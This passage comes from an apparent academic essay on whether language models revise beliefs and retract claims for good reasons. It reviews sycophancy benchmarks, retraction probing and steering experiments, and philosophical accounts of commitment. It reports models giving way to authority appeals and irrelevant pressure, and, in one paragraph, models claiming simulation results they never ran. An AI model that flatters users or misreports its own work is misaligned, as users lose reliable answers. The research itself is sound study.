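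These measurements depend a good deal on the set-up. The estimated effect of pressure on Qwen's verdicts was −0.13 when the comparison message still encouraged careful judgement, but 0.08 when it was neutral. Llama was also inconsistent, giving the same verdict on all three attempts only 48.6% of the time, compared with 97.9% for Qwen.

### When the evidence settles the answer

In everyday cases, people can reasonably disagree about how strongly a user's claim counts as evidence. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by introducing BeliefTrack, a benchmark that uses puzzles in which the evidence determines exactly which answers remain possible.

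In one kind of puzzle, a hidden rule accepts some sets of three numbers and rejects others. Suppose there are three candidate rules: the numbers increase, their sum is over 10, or the largest and smallest differ by at most 5. If the rule accepts 2, 4, 6, all three candidates remain possible. If it rejects 1, 2, 3, only "sum over 10" remains, because the other two would have accepted those numbers. The model is then told, as a correction, that the rule actually accepts 1, 2, 3. It should bring back the two candidates it had ruled out and drop "sum over 10". In the other kind of puzzle, the model has to work out which faults in an electrical circuit could explain a series of instrument readings.

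At each turn, a program works out which candidates fit the evidence so far, and the model has to name exactly those. This is a pure case of the standard of available support, because a model that names all the remaining candidates is right even if only one of them is true.

Xu and colleagues count three kinds of failure. A model may fail to keep the correct set of candidates when new evidence only repeats earlier information, fail to change the set after a correction, or abandon a correct set when someone adds an irrelevant remark. They ran each puzzle three times and counted it as failed if any run failed. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B before and after training on the number puzzles only.

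| Failure | Number puzzles, before | Number puzzles, after | Circuit puzzles, before | Circuit puzzles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to keep the answer | 47.0% | 6.0% | 43.2% | 20.0% |
| Failing to change it | 60.0% | 8.0% | 62.7% | 21.4% |
| Giving in to irrelevant remarks | 83.7% | 18.6% | 95.4% | 34.9% |

The strict scoring makes the failure rates higher than they would be for a single attempt. If the runs were independent, a failure rate of 47% would mean that about 19% of individual runs went wrong. The larger models Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 still had error rates between 20.0% and 46.7% on 135 number puzzles with irrelevant remarks.

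Appeals to authority did the most damage, more than remarks that encouraged the model's current answer or put the model under stress. An expert's disagreement can be a good reason to check one's work, but checking these puzzles would confirm the correct set of candidates, so the disagreement should not affect the final answer.

The training rewarded the model for how closely its set of candidates matched the correct one. If only "sum over 10" was still possible and the model named that and one other rule, it earned half the reward. The model became better both at keeping its answer and at changing it, with no sign of the trade-off that Ma and colleagues often found. It also learned to ignore most irrelevant remarks, although none appeared in its training. One likely reason is that the reward depended on what the evidence supported at each turn, so the model could not reliably earn it by always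 holding firm or always giving way. Outside such puzzles, someone would have to decide what the evidence supports before a program could reward it. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much could stop responding to legitimate feedback.

### Bad judgement or no judgement?

These failures may occur because models weigh evidence badly, as people do, giving too much weight to titles, confidence and repetition. Or models may respond to words that usually accompany good evidence, such as "professor", "textbook" and "official", without understanding how evidence supports a claim.

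Some of the best evidence that models behave like people comes from moral questions. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then tested the models for three patterns known from social psychology.

People tend to accept views close to their own and reject distant ones, and the models mostly did the same. After GPT-5.4-mini was given an argument for a position two points from its original answer, 73% of the probability that the original answer lost went to the recommended position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the recommended position in the 157 trials where it was four or more points from the model's original answer.

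Second, people defend positions they have committed to. The researchers told each model that it had previously given an answer it had not favoured. GPT-4o switched to that answer 91% of the time, compared with 44% when the researchers attributed it to the user and 17% when they attributed it to another AI. Much of the effect depended on the word "your" in "your previous answer". The effect was much weaker in newer models, and GPT-5.4 switched only 12% of the time when told the answer had been its own.

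Third, people often give in to a unanimous group but hold out if even one other person agrees with them. The five more capable models in this test generally kept their initial positions when two of their three peers disagreed, and three of these models lost confidence only when all three peers disagreed. GPT-4o gained more confidence with one supporter and two opponents than with three supporters.

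Wang and Koch call these patterns "inherited rather than rational", on the grounds that neither closeness to one's own view nor the number of people who hold a view is evidence. That is too strong a claim about numbers, because agreement between independent people can be good evidence, and Shapira and colleagues treat it that way. But counting agreement as evidence would not explain why GPT-4o gained more confidence when two of its three peers opposed it.

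The study gives only limited support to the view that models weigh evidence as people do. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so we can't say how far a model should have moved. When the researchers repeated the test of distance on 17 factual questions, three of the four models showed no significant effect. A model trained on human writing might also reproduce the way people defer to a majority without sharing the process that leads people to defer.

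Reliance on cues doesn't distinguish models from people either, since most of us trust a textbook largely because it is a textbook. A model that responds only to cues should differ from a person when the cue is still present but no longer supports the answer. If we tell a student that the professor was reading from last year's answer sheet, she will stop relying on what he said, although he is still a professor. A model that responds only to the word "professor" will keep following him.

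An experiment to separate the two explanations could use the museum's notice and vary three things independently:

- who supplies the notice, the museum or an anonymous user;
- what it says, Monday hours for the museum or, in the same format, Monday hours for its car park;
- what the next sentence says, that the staff filled in the hours at random or something of the same length that has no bearing on them.

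If a model weighs evidence badly, the museum's name may influence it too much, but that influence should largely disappear when the notice is about the car park or when the staff made up the hours. If the model only responds to signs of credibility, an official notice should sway it nearly as much in every case.

Another variation would use a sign of credibility that the model could not have learned in training. The experimenter could tell the model that notices with a green stamp are right nine times out of ten and those with a blue stamp one time in ten, then swap the colours in half the conversations. A model that followed the more reliable stamp each time would be using what the stamp meant rather than an association with its colour. A better test would show the model a record of past notices and let it work out which stamp to trust, because even the words "right nine times out of ten"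 usually accompany reliable sources in its training texts.

Each of these five studies covers only part of the experiment. Shapira and colleagues varied the source and its stated reliability, but in their main tests the sources only named an answer, with no grounds for the models to assess. Ma and colleagues put different labels on the same evidence, but that evidence always supported the right answer. BeliefScope compares evidence with text irrelevant to the claim, but doesn't vary the source's credibility. BeliefTrack sets an authority against conclusive evidence, but never gives the model a reason to distrust the authority. Wang and Koch varied who was said to hold a view, but on questions where nobody can say which view the evidence supports.

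## What is a retraction, and do models make them?

The experiments on evidence and pressure tested whether a model's answer changed, but a changed answer is not enough for a retraction. A museum attendant who says "We're closed on Mondays" and a minute later "We're open on Mondays" has changed her answer, but the visitor now has two claims from her and can't tell which one she stands by. If she says "Sorry, I was wrong about Mondays", she has taken back the first claim. The visitor should stop relying on it and can no longer ask her to defend it.

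### Cancelling a commitment

Caponetto, in *Actually, Scratch That!*, defines retraction as a speech act that ends the normative effects of an earlier speech act, meaning the obligations and permissions it created. Saying "closed" obliged the attendant to give the visitor reasons if asked, and permitted the visitor to repeat the claim on the attendant's authority. A retraction ends both the obligation and the permission, but it does not undo what the claim caused, so it would not reverse a train rebooking if the visitor had already made one.

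If the attendant makes the claim at time *t* and retracts it at *t*′, the retraction ends her commitment from *t*′ onwards. As Ball notes in *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory*, it does not change the fact that she made the claim and was committed to it between *t* and *t*′, so a visitor who stayed away in the meantime can still complain. Ball uses this to argue that asserting something must create a commitment, because otherwise a retraction would have nothing to cancel.

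A sceptic about language models can object that if a model's first answer created no commitment, "I was mistaken" has nothing to cancel. Caponetto's account also implies this, since she holds that one can only take back an act that took effect. She contrasts retraction with annulment, in which people discover that an act never took effect, as when a couple learn that a fake priest married them. On the sceptic's view, we should treat all of a chatbot's answers like that wedding, and its retractions would have no effect either.

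Egan (2023), in *Norms and Effects for Assertion and Retraction*, asks whether retracting is a distinct act or just another name for a familiar one, such as asserting the opposite, criticising what one said or apologising for it. The museum attendant can do each of these without retracting anything.

If she says "open" after "closed" without withdrawing "closed", she contradicts herself and is committed to both claims. She can retract without asserting the opposite by saying "I take that back, I'd have to check." If she responds to the visitor's doubts by recommending the café, she has changed the subject, and her claim stands. If she says "I'm sorry, we're closed on Mondays", she apologises while standing by her claim. Even an apology for having said something is, in Caponetto's terms, only *about* the earlier statement and leaves its effects in place. So a chatbot that writes "I apologise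 for the confusion" may not have taken anything back.

Caponetto also distinguishes retracting from denying. Someone who says "I never said that" is trying to avoid responsibility for a statement, whereas someone who retracts a statement admits having made it. She need not admit fault, because she may have had excellent reasons for saying it.

*Nevermind*, a paper on retraction as a speech act, treats retraction as a proposal to update the common ground, as Stalnaker treats assertion. It describes retracting as the cooperative thing to do when a speaker realises that what she said isn't true, but adds that retracting takes effort and makes her lose face. That gives people a reason not to retract, which makes their retractions informative. An attendant who admits a mistake in front of her colleagues probably thinks she made one. A chatbot has no obvious face to lose, so its "I was mistaken"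 is weaker evidence that anything in it registered a mistake.

### Must a speaker retract a false claim?

The best-known rule for retraction comes from the philosopher John MacFarlane's book *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014). Santos (2017), in *How to Dispel the Asymmetry Concerning Retraction*, sets out the two rules that MacFarlane thinks partly define assertion. The first permits a speaker to assert something only if it is true as judged from her situation when she speaks. The second, the Retraction Rule, requires her to take back an earlier assertion if it was not true as judged from her current situation.

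MacFarlane designed the rule for claims whose truth, he thinks, depends on who is judging. As a child he told his mother that fish sticks were tasty. He no longer likes them, so by his present standard the claim was false and he must retract it if someone brings it up. Opening hours are simpler because they don't depend on taste. If the museum was open on Mondays when the model answered "closed", the rule requires a retraction. It doesn't require one if the museum starts opening on Mondays next year, because this year's "closed" was true of the hours it described.

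Whether a speaker must retract a claim is separate from whether she did anything wrong by making it. Santos quotes MacFarlane's distinction between being wrong *in* claiming something, because it was false, and being wrong *to* claim it. If last week's notice said "closed", the attendant may have been right to repeat it, but must still take it back. Conversely, MacFarlane (2016), in *Replies to Egan, Schroeder, and Harman*, discusses predictions that a speaker had no right to make because nothing had yet settled the matter. If the prediction comes true, she doesn't have to retract it, even if someone proves that she broke the norm by making it. Similarly, a model that guessed "closed" and was right wouldn't have to retract the claim under MacFarlane's rule, although Brandom would expect it to withdraw the claim if it couldn't defend it.

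Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, review experiments on whether ordinary speakers accept such a rule. In one, participants read about John, who says at age five that fish sticks are delicious and twenty years later no longer likes them. Participants disagreed with his sister when she told him that he was required to take back what he said, and also when she said that his earlier claim was false.

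In another experiment, by Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin, Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, and then George gets an email from Joe, who is in Berkeley. Participants did not think Sally's statement was false, but they agreed it would be appropriate for her to take it back. Kneer repeated the experiment and also asked whether she was *required* to take it back, and participants thought she was not.

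Kneer and Marsili conclude that truth is a standard of success for assertions, not a condition for being allowed to make them. A footballer who misses a penalty has failed at the aim of the kick but hasn't committed a foul. Similarly, they argue, a speaker whose reasonable claim turns out to be false has failed without breaking a rule, so it makes sense for her to retract the claim, but she isn't obliged to.

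The data support this for matters of taste and claims about what might be so, but they provide much less evidence about plain facts such as opening hours. Participants thought that John's and Sally's statements had not been false when made, so it is unsurprising that they didn't demand retractions. Knobe and Yalcin's study used a plain factual claim, that Joe *is* in Boston, only as a comparison. Kneer and Marsili also mention a study in which participants somewhat agreed that a speaker had to take back calling a basketball player "lousy" after he won an award, and agreed more when the remark was public. They suspect that a moral rule against insulting people influenced the answers.

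A speaker may also have an obligation after she finds out that she was wrong. An attendant who reads the new schedule, sees the visitor writing "closed Mondays" in her diary and keeps quiet has done something worse than fall short of an aim. Kneer and Marsili's view allows that the attendant did nothing wrong when she first said "closed", but it doesn't explain why her silence is wrong. The commitment account does, because it holds that in making the claim she also committed herself to giving it up if it was defeated.

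### Making a model continue after its own mistake

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether three small models ever withdraw a false answer without a challenge from the user. They wanted mistakes that each model could recognise, since a model that doesn't know where a politician was born can't be expected to correct itself.

They used two kinds of question that models often get wrong. One asks for someone with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. The other asks for the child of a celebrity's little-known parent. Models can often name a film star's mother but can't name the star when given the mother.

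The researchers collected each model's own answers. If a model had answered "Hillary Clinton" to the question about New York, for example, they asked it separately where she was born and what her profession was. They kept a wrong answer if the model's replies conflicted with what the original question asked for. They also collected correct answers whose details the model could confirm.

They then gave the model the original question again, with the answer already written as the start of its reply, and let it continue. The model could stop there, add a harmless detail, or say that the answer was wrong, but it wasn't asked to check. A larger model judged whether the continuation took the answer back, and agreed with human judges on 77 of 80 examples.

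| Model | Wrong answers retracted, profession and birthplace | Wrong answers retracted, celebrity's child |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Olmo2-7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

The models rarely retracted an answer, but the answers they did retract were mostly wrong. On the birthplace questions, between 88% and 99% of the retracted answers were wrong, compared with half of all answers. Larger models seem to retract more of their wrong answers, since a Llama model with 70 billion weights retracted 53% of its wrong answers to these questions.

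Even these rates may be too high, because the judge counted any explicit sign that the answer didn't fully fit as a retraction. Its instructions include the example of a reply that offers someone as a football manager from Sydney, then adds that he was born in Melbourne, near Sydney. By Caponetto's definition, a speaker who says this has given the listener grounds to object but has not yet withdrawn the name.

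The rates also depended heavily on wording. On the birthplace questions, Llama-3.1-8B usually stopped right after the name, which left no room for a retraction. When the researchers added the word "is" after the name, so the model had to finish a sentence, it retracted 57.4% of its wrong answers instead of 25.8%. Adding "is" made almost no difference on the celebrity questions. Beginning the question with "Can you name" raised the rate to 46.1%, while "Just name one" lowered it to 5.8%. A person told to just name one will also say less, so brevity explains some of this. But whether a speaker still stands by an answer shouldn't depend on whether the word "is" comes next.

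### An internal sign of error

Yang and Jia considered two explanations for the missing retractions. The model might treat its wrong answer as right while it is answering, or it might register the mistake and not mention it. To find out which, they trained probes on the models' activations just after an answer. The training examples came from three general-knowledge quizzes and included equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but no retractions. Each probe learned to score right answers high and wrong answers low.

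The researchers then applied the probes to the models' own answers about politicians and celebrities. The scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones well, but they predicted retractions much better, and models tended to retract answers with low scores. When a model did not retract a mistake, the probe usually scored it as correct, which favours the first explanation. Yang and Jia therefore call the score a measure of the model's belief at that moment, as distinct from the knowledge it shows when asked about the same fact separately.

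The probe's signal seems closer to "that's wrong" than to "I'm not sure". Yang and Jia checked this on Llama-3.1-8B by trying to predict retractions from three measures of uncertainty, such as how much the model's answers varied when they sampled it five times. These measures scored between 0.505 and 0.533, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

People make similar slips. Someone playing a quick quiz may blurt out "Hillary Clinton" and feel no doubt, although she would say "Chicago" at once if asked where Clinton was born. We would say that she had the information and didn't use it. But a person's slip usually bothers her a moment later, while the small models failed to retract more than 70% of theirs on both sets of questions.

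A probe can pick up a property that merely correlates with the one it was trained to find, as we saw when discussing beliefs. Here the probe might be detecting a readiness to write "but" or "however", and calling that readiness a belief would tell us only that a retraction is coming. The probe's training counts against this, because the quizzes it was trained on contained no retractions. Still, a correlation between the state and retractions doesn't show whether the state helps produce them.

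### Changing the signal by hand

To test that, Yang and Jia altered the state directly. For each of several layers, they averaged the activations after correct quiz answers and after incorrect ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

*v* = average(correct) − average(incorrect)

When a model had just finished an answer, they replaced its activations *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v* or *h*′ = *h* − α*v*

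where α sets the strength of the push. Adding *v* moves the model towards "correct", and subtracting it moves the model towards "incorrect". They did this only at the last token of the answer and left the rest of the reply alone.

All three models retracted more than 70% of the time on both sets of questions when steered towards "incorrect", and almost never when steered towards "correct". The replies often read like ordinary corrections. After naming Sterling K. Brown as an actor born in Johannesburg, a steered model wrote that he isn't from there and named Sharlto Copley instead.

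Further tests suggest that steering changed how the model represented the answer. Attention determines how strongly a later token draws on an earlier one and what information it takes. When the researchers copied only the attention strengths from a steered run into an ordinary one, retractions rose slightly. When they copied the information, retractions rose much more, and in one test with Llama-3.1-8B they rose as much as under full steering.

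So the model has an internal state that resembles a judgement of error in one important respect. The model withdraws an answer when the state is present and keeps it when the state is absent. This is some evidence that "I was mistaken" is more than a polite phrase copied from training texts, because such a phrase would more likely depend on the tone of a conversation than on a state that separates right from wrong answers in an unrelated quiz.

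The same experiment also supports the purely causal reading, because the push worked whether or not the answer was wrong. On the birthplace questions, Llama-3.1-8B normally retracted 26% of its wrong answers and about 3% of its right ones (calculated from the published rates). Pushed towards "incorrect", it retracted 93% of the wrong answers and about 87% of the right ones. The facts about the birthplaces were the same in both conditions, and the only difference was the list of numbers the researchers had added.

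This is like the case of the traveller and the drug. If a drug convinces her that her train does not leave from platform 4, she will sincerely take back her statement that it does. Her judgement leads to the retraction in the normal way, but she did not reach that judgement for a reason. To revise for a reason, evidence must lead to the judgement, and the judgement must lead to the retraction. Steering establishes the second link but bypasses the first. The best evidence for the first link is that the unsteered model retracted wrong answers far more often than right ones, though it failed to retract most of its wrong answers.

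Training can strengthen that first connection. Yang and Jia trained each model to add "is the correct answer" after right answers and "is not the correct answer" after wrong ones. On new birthplace questions, Llama-3.1-8B then rejected 84.5% of its wrong answers, but also roughly a quarter of its right ones. The original probes, without being retrained, matched the facts better than before, so training seems to have improved the model's internal judgement, not just taught it a phrase. The original steering vectors still controlled what it said.

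The researchers also trained a separate probe on the model's own right and wrong answers, used it to classify each new answer as correct or incorrect, and steered the model accordingly. The model then retracted 74.2% of its wrong answers, and about four in five of its retractions were of wrong answers. The probe could only have worked if the activations held information about correctness that the model was barely using. But the probe determined which answers to withdraw and the model only worded the retractions, so it is hard to credit the model with noticing its errors.

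### When a model corrects its own working

Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which write out long working before giving a final answer. They say in a footnote that these models often write phrases like "Wait, no, that's not right" and also explore unnecessary alternatives. They cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which researchers trained models to correct themselves without prompting, including one study that used school mathematics problems.

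A "wait" in the middle of a reasoning model's working is usually not a retraction, even if it reflects a real change of mind. By Caponetto's account, a speaker must address a retraction to the people she made the claim to, and they must recognise it. A student who crosses out a line in her notes isn't retracting it, because she hadn't told anyone that it was true. Similarly, if a model writes "closed", then "wait, the notice is newer than the website", and finally tells the user "open", it has asserted at most "open". Sometimes the model writes "wait" without changing its mind at all, as when it checks a step and then keeps it.

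A separate question is whether a written correction shows what changed the answer. A small experiment by Yang and Jia bears on this, although it used Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model. They took 188 arithmetic word problems that Llama had got wrong, had another model mark the first wrong token, and steered Llama at that token and the nine before it. In one problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin again. The right answer is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. Llama had written that she needed to download only the remaining 60%. When steered towards "incorrect", it wrote the same thing, then added that Carla has to restart from the beginning and so must download the entire file again.

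Across all the problems, steering the model towards "incorrect" led it to the right final answer in 37.8% of cases, compared with 17.6% when steering it towards "correct". Every unsteered attempt had failed, so simply disturbing the model at the right moment seems to help sometimes. Only the difference of about 20 percentage points is therefore good evidence that a judgement of error led to the right answers.

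In the Carla example, the model's correction gives an excellent reason, taken straight from the problem. But without steering, the model had read the same problem and did not use that reason. The researchers' intervention made the difference, and nothing in the text shows this. A reader who saw only the text would conclude that the model had reread the problem and noticed the restart. Perhaps it did, if the steering led it to check its work and the check turned up the restart, but the text would be the same if it did not.

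Once the model has written that Carla must begin again, that sentence is part of the context and may still affect the rest of the calculation. An experimenter could test this by deleting the sentence and letting the model continue. If the model still reached 160 minutes, something other than the sentence must have produced the correction. If it went back to using the remaining 60%, the correction depended on the sentence. The experimenter could also replace the sentence with one that objects for a silly reason, such as that Carla's computer is blue. If the model recalculated just as well after that, it would be responding to the presence of an objection and not to the reason given.

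Sometimes we can tell without an experiment that a model's stated basis for an answer is false. Some of the models that Filbry and colleagues tested on protein problems reported results from simulations they had never run, so those simulations cannot have produced their answers. A correction that says "I checked the museum's website, and I was mistaken" deserves the same suspicion if the model had no way to open the website.

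### What "I was mistaken" would have to cancel

In version B of the museum conversation, the user pastes in the official notice and the model replies, "You are right, I was mistaken. The museum is open on Mondays." Suppose its first answer created a commitment. Santos lists "I was mistaken" among the usual English phrases for retracting, and the next sentence makes clear what the model is taking back. If the first answer had also given a ticket price and an address, the user would not know from "I was mistaken" alone which of the three to stop relying on.

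The internal signal that Yang and Jia measured does not affect whether the words cancel the commitment. Caponetto says that a sincere retractor wants to undo her earlier act and believes that her words can do so, but that an insincere retraction generally still works. An attendant who says "I take that back" only to end an argument has still taken her statement back, and the visitor can no longer cite her as support for it. So a model could cancel a commitment without revising any belief. A steered model that withdraws a true answer would be an example, if it has commitments at all. The signal matters when we want to know whether the model gave up "closed" because something in it judged "closed" to be false. Yang and Jia studied only unprompted retractions, so an experimenter would have to measure the signal before and after the user's message to find out. If the notice changed the signal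 and a bare "Are you sure?" produced the same apology without changing it, the two apologies would have different causes.

The model's later behaviour also has to fit its retraction. Caponetto's example of a failure is a speaker who retracts a claim and then presupposes it. For her, the retraction is defective but still stands, which is why the user can object if the model later plans their week around a closed Monday. This is particularly difficult for a language model, because it has to treat "closed" as withdrawn while its first answer stays in the context, where attention can still draw on it.

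We can test how well it does this. Let *x* be a later reply that makes sense only if the museum is open on Mondays, such as "You could go on Monday morning." Start one conversation in which the model says "closed", reads the notice and retracts, and another in which it reads the notice before saying anything about Mondays. Then ask for a plan for the week in both. If the retraction has done its job,

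P(*x* | "closed", notice, retraction) ≈ P(*x* | notice)

If the first probability is clearly lower, the withdrawn answer is still influencing the plan. A third conversation would test whether the words "I was mistaken" have any effect of their own. In it, the model says "closed", reads the notice and replies only "The museum is open on Mondays". If this reply removed the influence of "closed" just as completely, then "I was mistaken" made no difference to what the model did next, though the user could still learn from it which of two conflicting answers to drop.

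If the model in version A had no grounds for "closed", it should have withdrawn the claim and said that it didn't know, which would have cancelled one commitment without creating another. Instead it asserted "open". If the user then asks whether it is sure, and the model apologises and goes back to "closed", it has retracted its retraction. Caponetto allows that speakers can do this, and a good reason might justify it. But if every doubt produces another apology and reversal, each retraction lasts only until the next question, and the user never has an answer she could pass on to a friend.

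## How long does a model's commitment last, and whose commitment is it?

Suppose the model reads the notice, takes back its claim that the museum is closed, says it is open and plans the user's week accordingly. The next morning the user starts a new conversation and asks the same question, and the model answers that the museum is closed on Mondays.

If a museum attendant did this, we would say that she had gone back on her word or forgotten it. If her colleague told the visitor "closed" the next morning, we would say only that the two of them disagreed. A commitment binds whoever made it, so we have to know whether we are dealing with the same speaker. An attendant who forgets what she said is still committed to it, but only because the visitor can still find her and remind her.

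The individuation problem, as philosophers call it, is to say which of a model's activities belong to one speaker or mind. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare the main candidates.

### The weights

The weights last longest. A developer may leave them unchanged for months and use them to answer every user. But the user's notice did not change the weights, so they contain no trace of the correction after her conversation ends.

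According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosopher David Chalmers gives three reasons for denying that we talk to the model itself, meaning the mathematical function that the weights define: it is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single description of its beliefs fits. The last two are also reasons to doubt that the weights hold commitments. Because the weights cannot change during a conversation, they cannot take anything back in it. And if they were committed to whatever the model said, they would be committed to "open" in a conversation where somebody had pasted in the notice and to "closed" in thousands of others at the same moment.

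The weights do contain a standing tendency to answer "closed" without the notice and "open" with it. That tendency is more like an attendant's temperament than like anything she has told a visitor.

The hardware is no better a candidate for holding the commitment, since one conversation can pass through servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip handles many conversations at once.

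### The conversation

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix lets him describe how they behave without settling whether they have minds. He thinks they are best understood as virtual entities tied to conversation-based memory threads, so a quasi-agent is neither the model nor a machine that runs it.

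On this view, the same quasi-agent said "closed" and then took it back. The correction stays in the transcript when the user leaves the conversation, and if she returns to it next week, she can hold the same quasi-agent to "open". In a new conversation she meets a different quasi-agent, much as she might meet a different attendant who had the same training, and it breaks no commitment by saying "closed".

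The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that one speaker persists through even a single conversation. As Beckmann and Butlin report his argument, the network runs anew for each token, and only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one run to the next. He calls the apparent speaker a "persisting interlocutor illusion".

Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention provides a much richer connection. As the network processes each token, it stores vectors that later tokens can draw on. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on

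8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens = 64,000

separate links, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles an intention. When researchers asked a Claude model for a line to rhyme with "grab it", an internal feature for "rabbit" became active before the model wrote the first word, and the line duly ended in "rabbit". Somebody reading the transcript halfway through the line would not have found the plan there.

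This dispute matters when a product switches models partway through a conversation, for instance to send a harder question to a model that reasons at length. The new model cannot use the old one's stored vectors, so it has to process the transcript again with its own weights. Chalmers thinks the same quasi-agent continues through the switch, whereas Beckmann and Butlin think a second mind takes over. On Beckmann and Butlin's view, if the switch came just after "I was mistaken", the mind that went on to plan the user's week would not be the one that had said "closed" and taken it back.

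Even if Beckmann and Butlin are right about minds, Chalmers's answer seems better for commitments. The user keeps track of commitments from the words on her screen, and the second model continues from those words under the same name. Similarly, a lawyer who takes over a case has none of her predecessor's thoughts, but she still has to honour what he agreed with the other side.

### The assistant character

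Another candidate is the character that the model plays. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to a player in Twenty Questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but the chatbot chooses no object and just gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, so every object that fits those answers is still possible. They argue that the chatbot likewise never commits to one character but maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far.

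If so, "I was mistaken" is a line that suits the character, and an actor who plays an apologetic attendant owes the audience no correction. But the game analogy counts more against an earlier belief than against a later commitment. Once the chatbot has said that its animal has four legs, it can't properly reveal that the animal is a pigeon. That constraint comes from what it has said, which is also where Brandom locates commitments. Suppose the model would answer "closed" in seven of ten replays of the museum conversation and "open" in the other three. Perhaps nothing in it had settled the question beforehand, but after it has answered "closed", the user can still hold it to that answer.

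On the *Large Language Models* page of his website, Shanahan advises caution for now about ascribing beliefs to language models, but says that changes to them could gradually make it legitimate to do so more literally.

Developers also train chatbots to play one character by default, the helpful assistant. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable profile of dispositions that we can recognise again and interpret as a character. They cite a study by Lu and colleagues, who recorded the activations of three open models as they played 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. In Gemma 2 27B, four directions in activation space accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The main direction in all three models ran from roles like the assistant to fantastical ones. This suggests that the assistant is an identifiable part of how the model works, rather than just one of the many characters it can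 improvise, though the evidence comes from a single study of fairly small models.

Whether a persona could hold the museum commitment depends on how we count personas. If the assistant is one mind that appears in every conversation where the model plays it, then that mind outlasts the user's conversation but loses the correction when the conversation ends, so the assistant again tells one person "open" and another "closed". If we instead count a new mind each time the persona changes within a conversation, the commitment could lose its holder before the conversation ends. Beckmann and Butlin concede that this second view is awkward, because the new mind would begin with access to everything its predecessor had said and represented. Personas seem better suited to explaining lasting values than to holding a claim about a museum's hours, which aren't part of anybody's character.

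A change of role can still affect what a model internally treats as true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on the activations of Gemma 3 27B as it processed "yes" and "no" answers to factual questions. They summarised the results with a margin, where φ is the probe's score for an answer:

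margin = Σ [φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)]

A question adds 5 to the margin if its true answer scores 3 and its false answer scores −2, and subtracts 5 if those scores are swapped. The researchers also trained the probe on conversations in which the user had declared an "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers, so that the probe would not merely detect which answer the situation called for.

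They then gave Gemma the script of a conversation in which a chatbot came to claim that it was conscious, and another in which a chatbot ended up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. When the script was an argument between two models, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think these results fit the idea that the representations follow the role the model is playing.

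Another system had written the lines that those scripts placed on Gemma's side of the conversation, and Gemma adapted to them much as it did when the researchers held a similar conversation with it directly. A person who found someone else's words in the record of her testimony could say "I never said that". If a model cannot tell its own earlier statements from planted ones, it might apologise as readily for a planted "closed" as for its own. An experimenter could test this by asking the model which earlier statements were its own.

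### A product with memory

A product can also carry information from one conversation to the next. Suppose it saves a note reading "The museum is open on Mondays, according to its official notice" and adds the note to the context whenever this user returns. The correction then lasts beyond the conversation for her, though the model still tells other users that the museum is closed on Mondays. If the company put the note in a store shared by all conversations, the correction would last for everyone.

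But a model can keep the text of a commitment without continuing to stand by it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports a related problem in persistent agents, which keep running and return to earlier work. One such agent had a persona set by its system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of its context. When work resumed after an interruption, the software restored the conversation history but left out those instructions. The history still described the persona, yet a single automated check-in message could make the agent revert to identifying itself as the underlying software. When the instructions stayed in place, the researchers observed no such failures in 46 trials. After a period of apparently normal conversation, all 17 agents with the instructions were still speaking as the persona, compared with only 1 of 18 without them. The study therefore distinguishes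 between an identity that the context describes and one that the agent enacts.

The same could happen to a commitment. The model might treat the saved note as just another document about the museum, or as its own claim to the user, which it must now defend or withdraw. The user could find out by saying, "Yesterday you told me it was open, but the door was locked." A model that has kept the commitment should take back its claim and reconsider any plan it based on that claim, whereas a model that only has a document can report that the document seems to be wrong.

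Of the four candidates, the conversation is the most plausible holder of the museum correction in an ordinary chatbot. A product with memory could extend the commitment beyond that conversation. Deleting the note would not cancel the commitment, just as an attendant does not cancel hers by losing her diary, but it could leave the user with nobody who could recognise the claim as their own.

### Beliefs that should be hard to lose

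Within a conversation, a commitment can also end too soon because the speaker gives way. Some readiness to give way is good when the claim is about opening hours, but other claims should last longer. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tests five such claims: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4.

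The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each conversation began with a false statement, which the model rejected. The researchers then pressured the model over several turns by appealing to trust between it and the user, raising general doubts about whether a model can know anything, exploiting its earlier concessions and criticising its way of arguing. They offered no evidence against the model's position.

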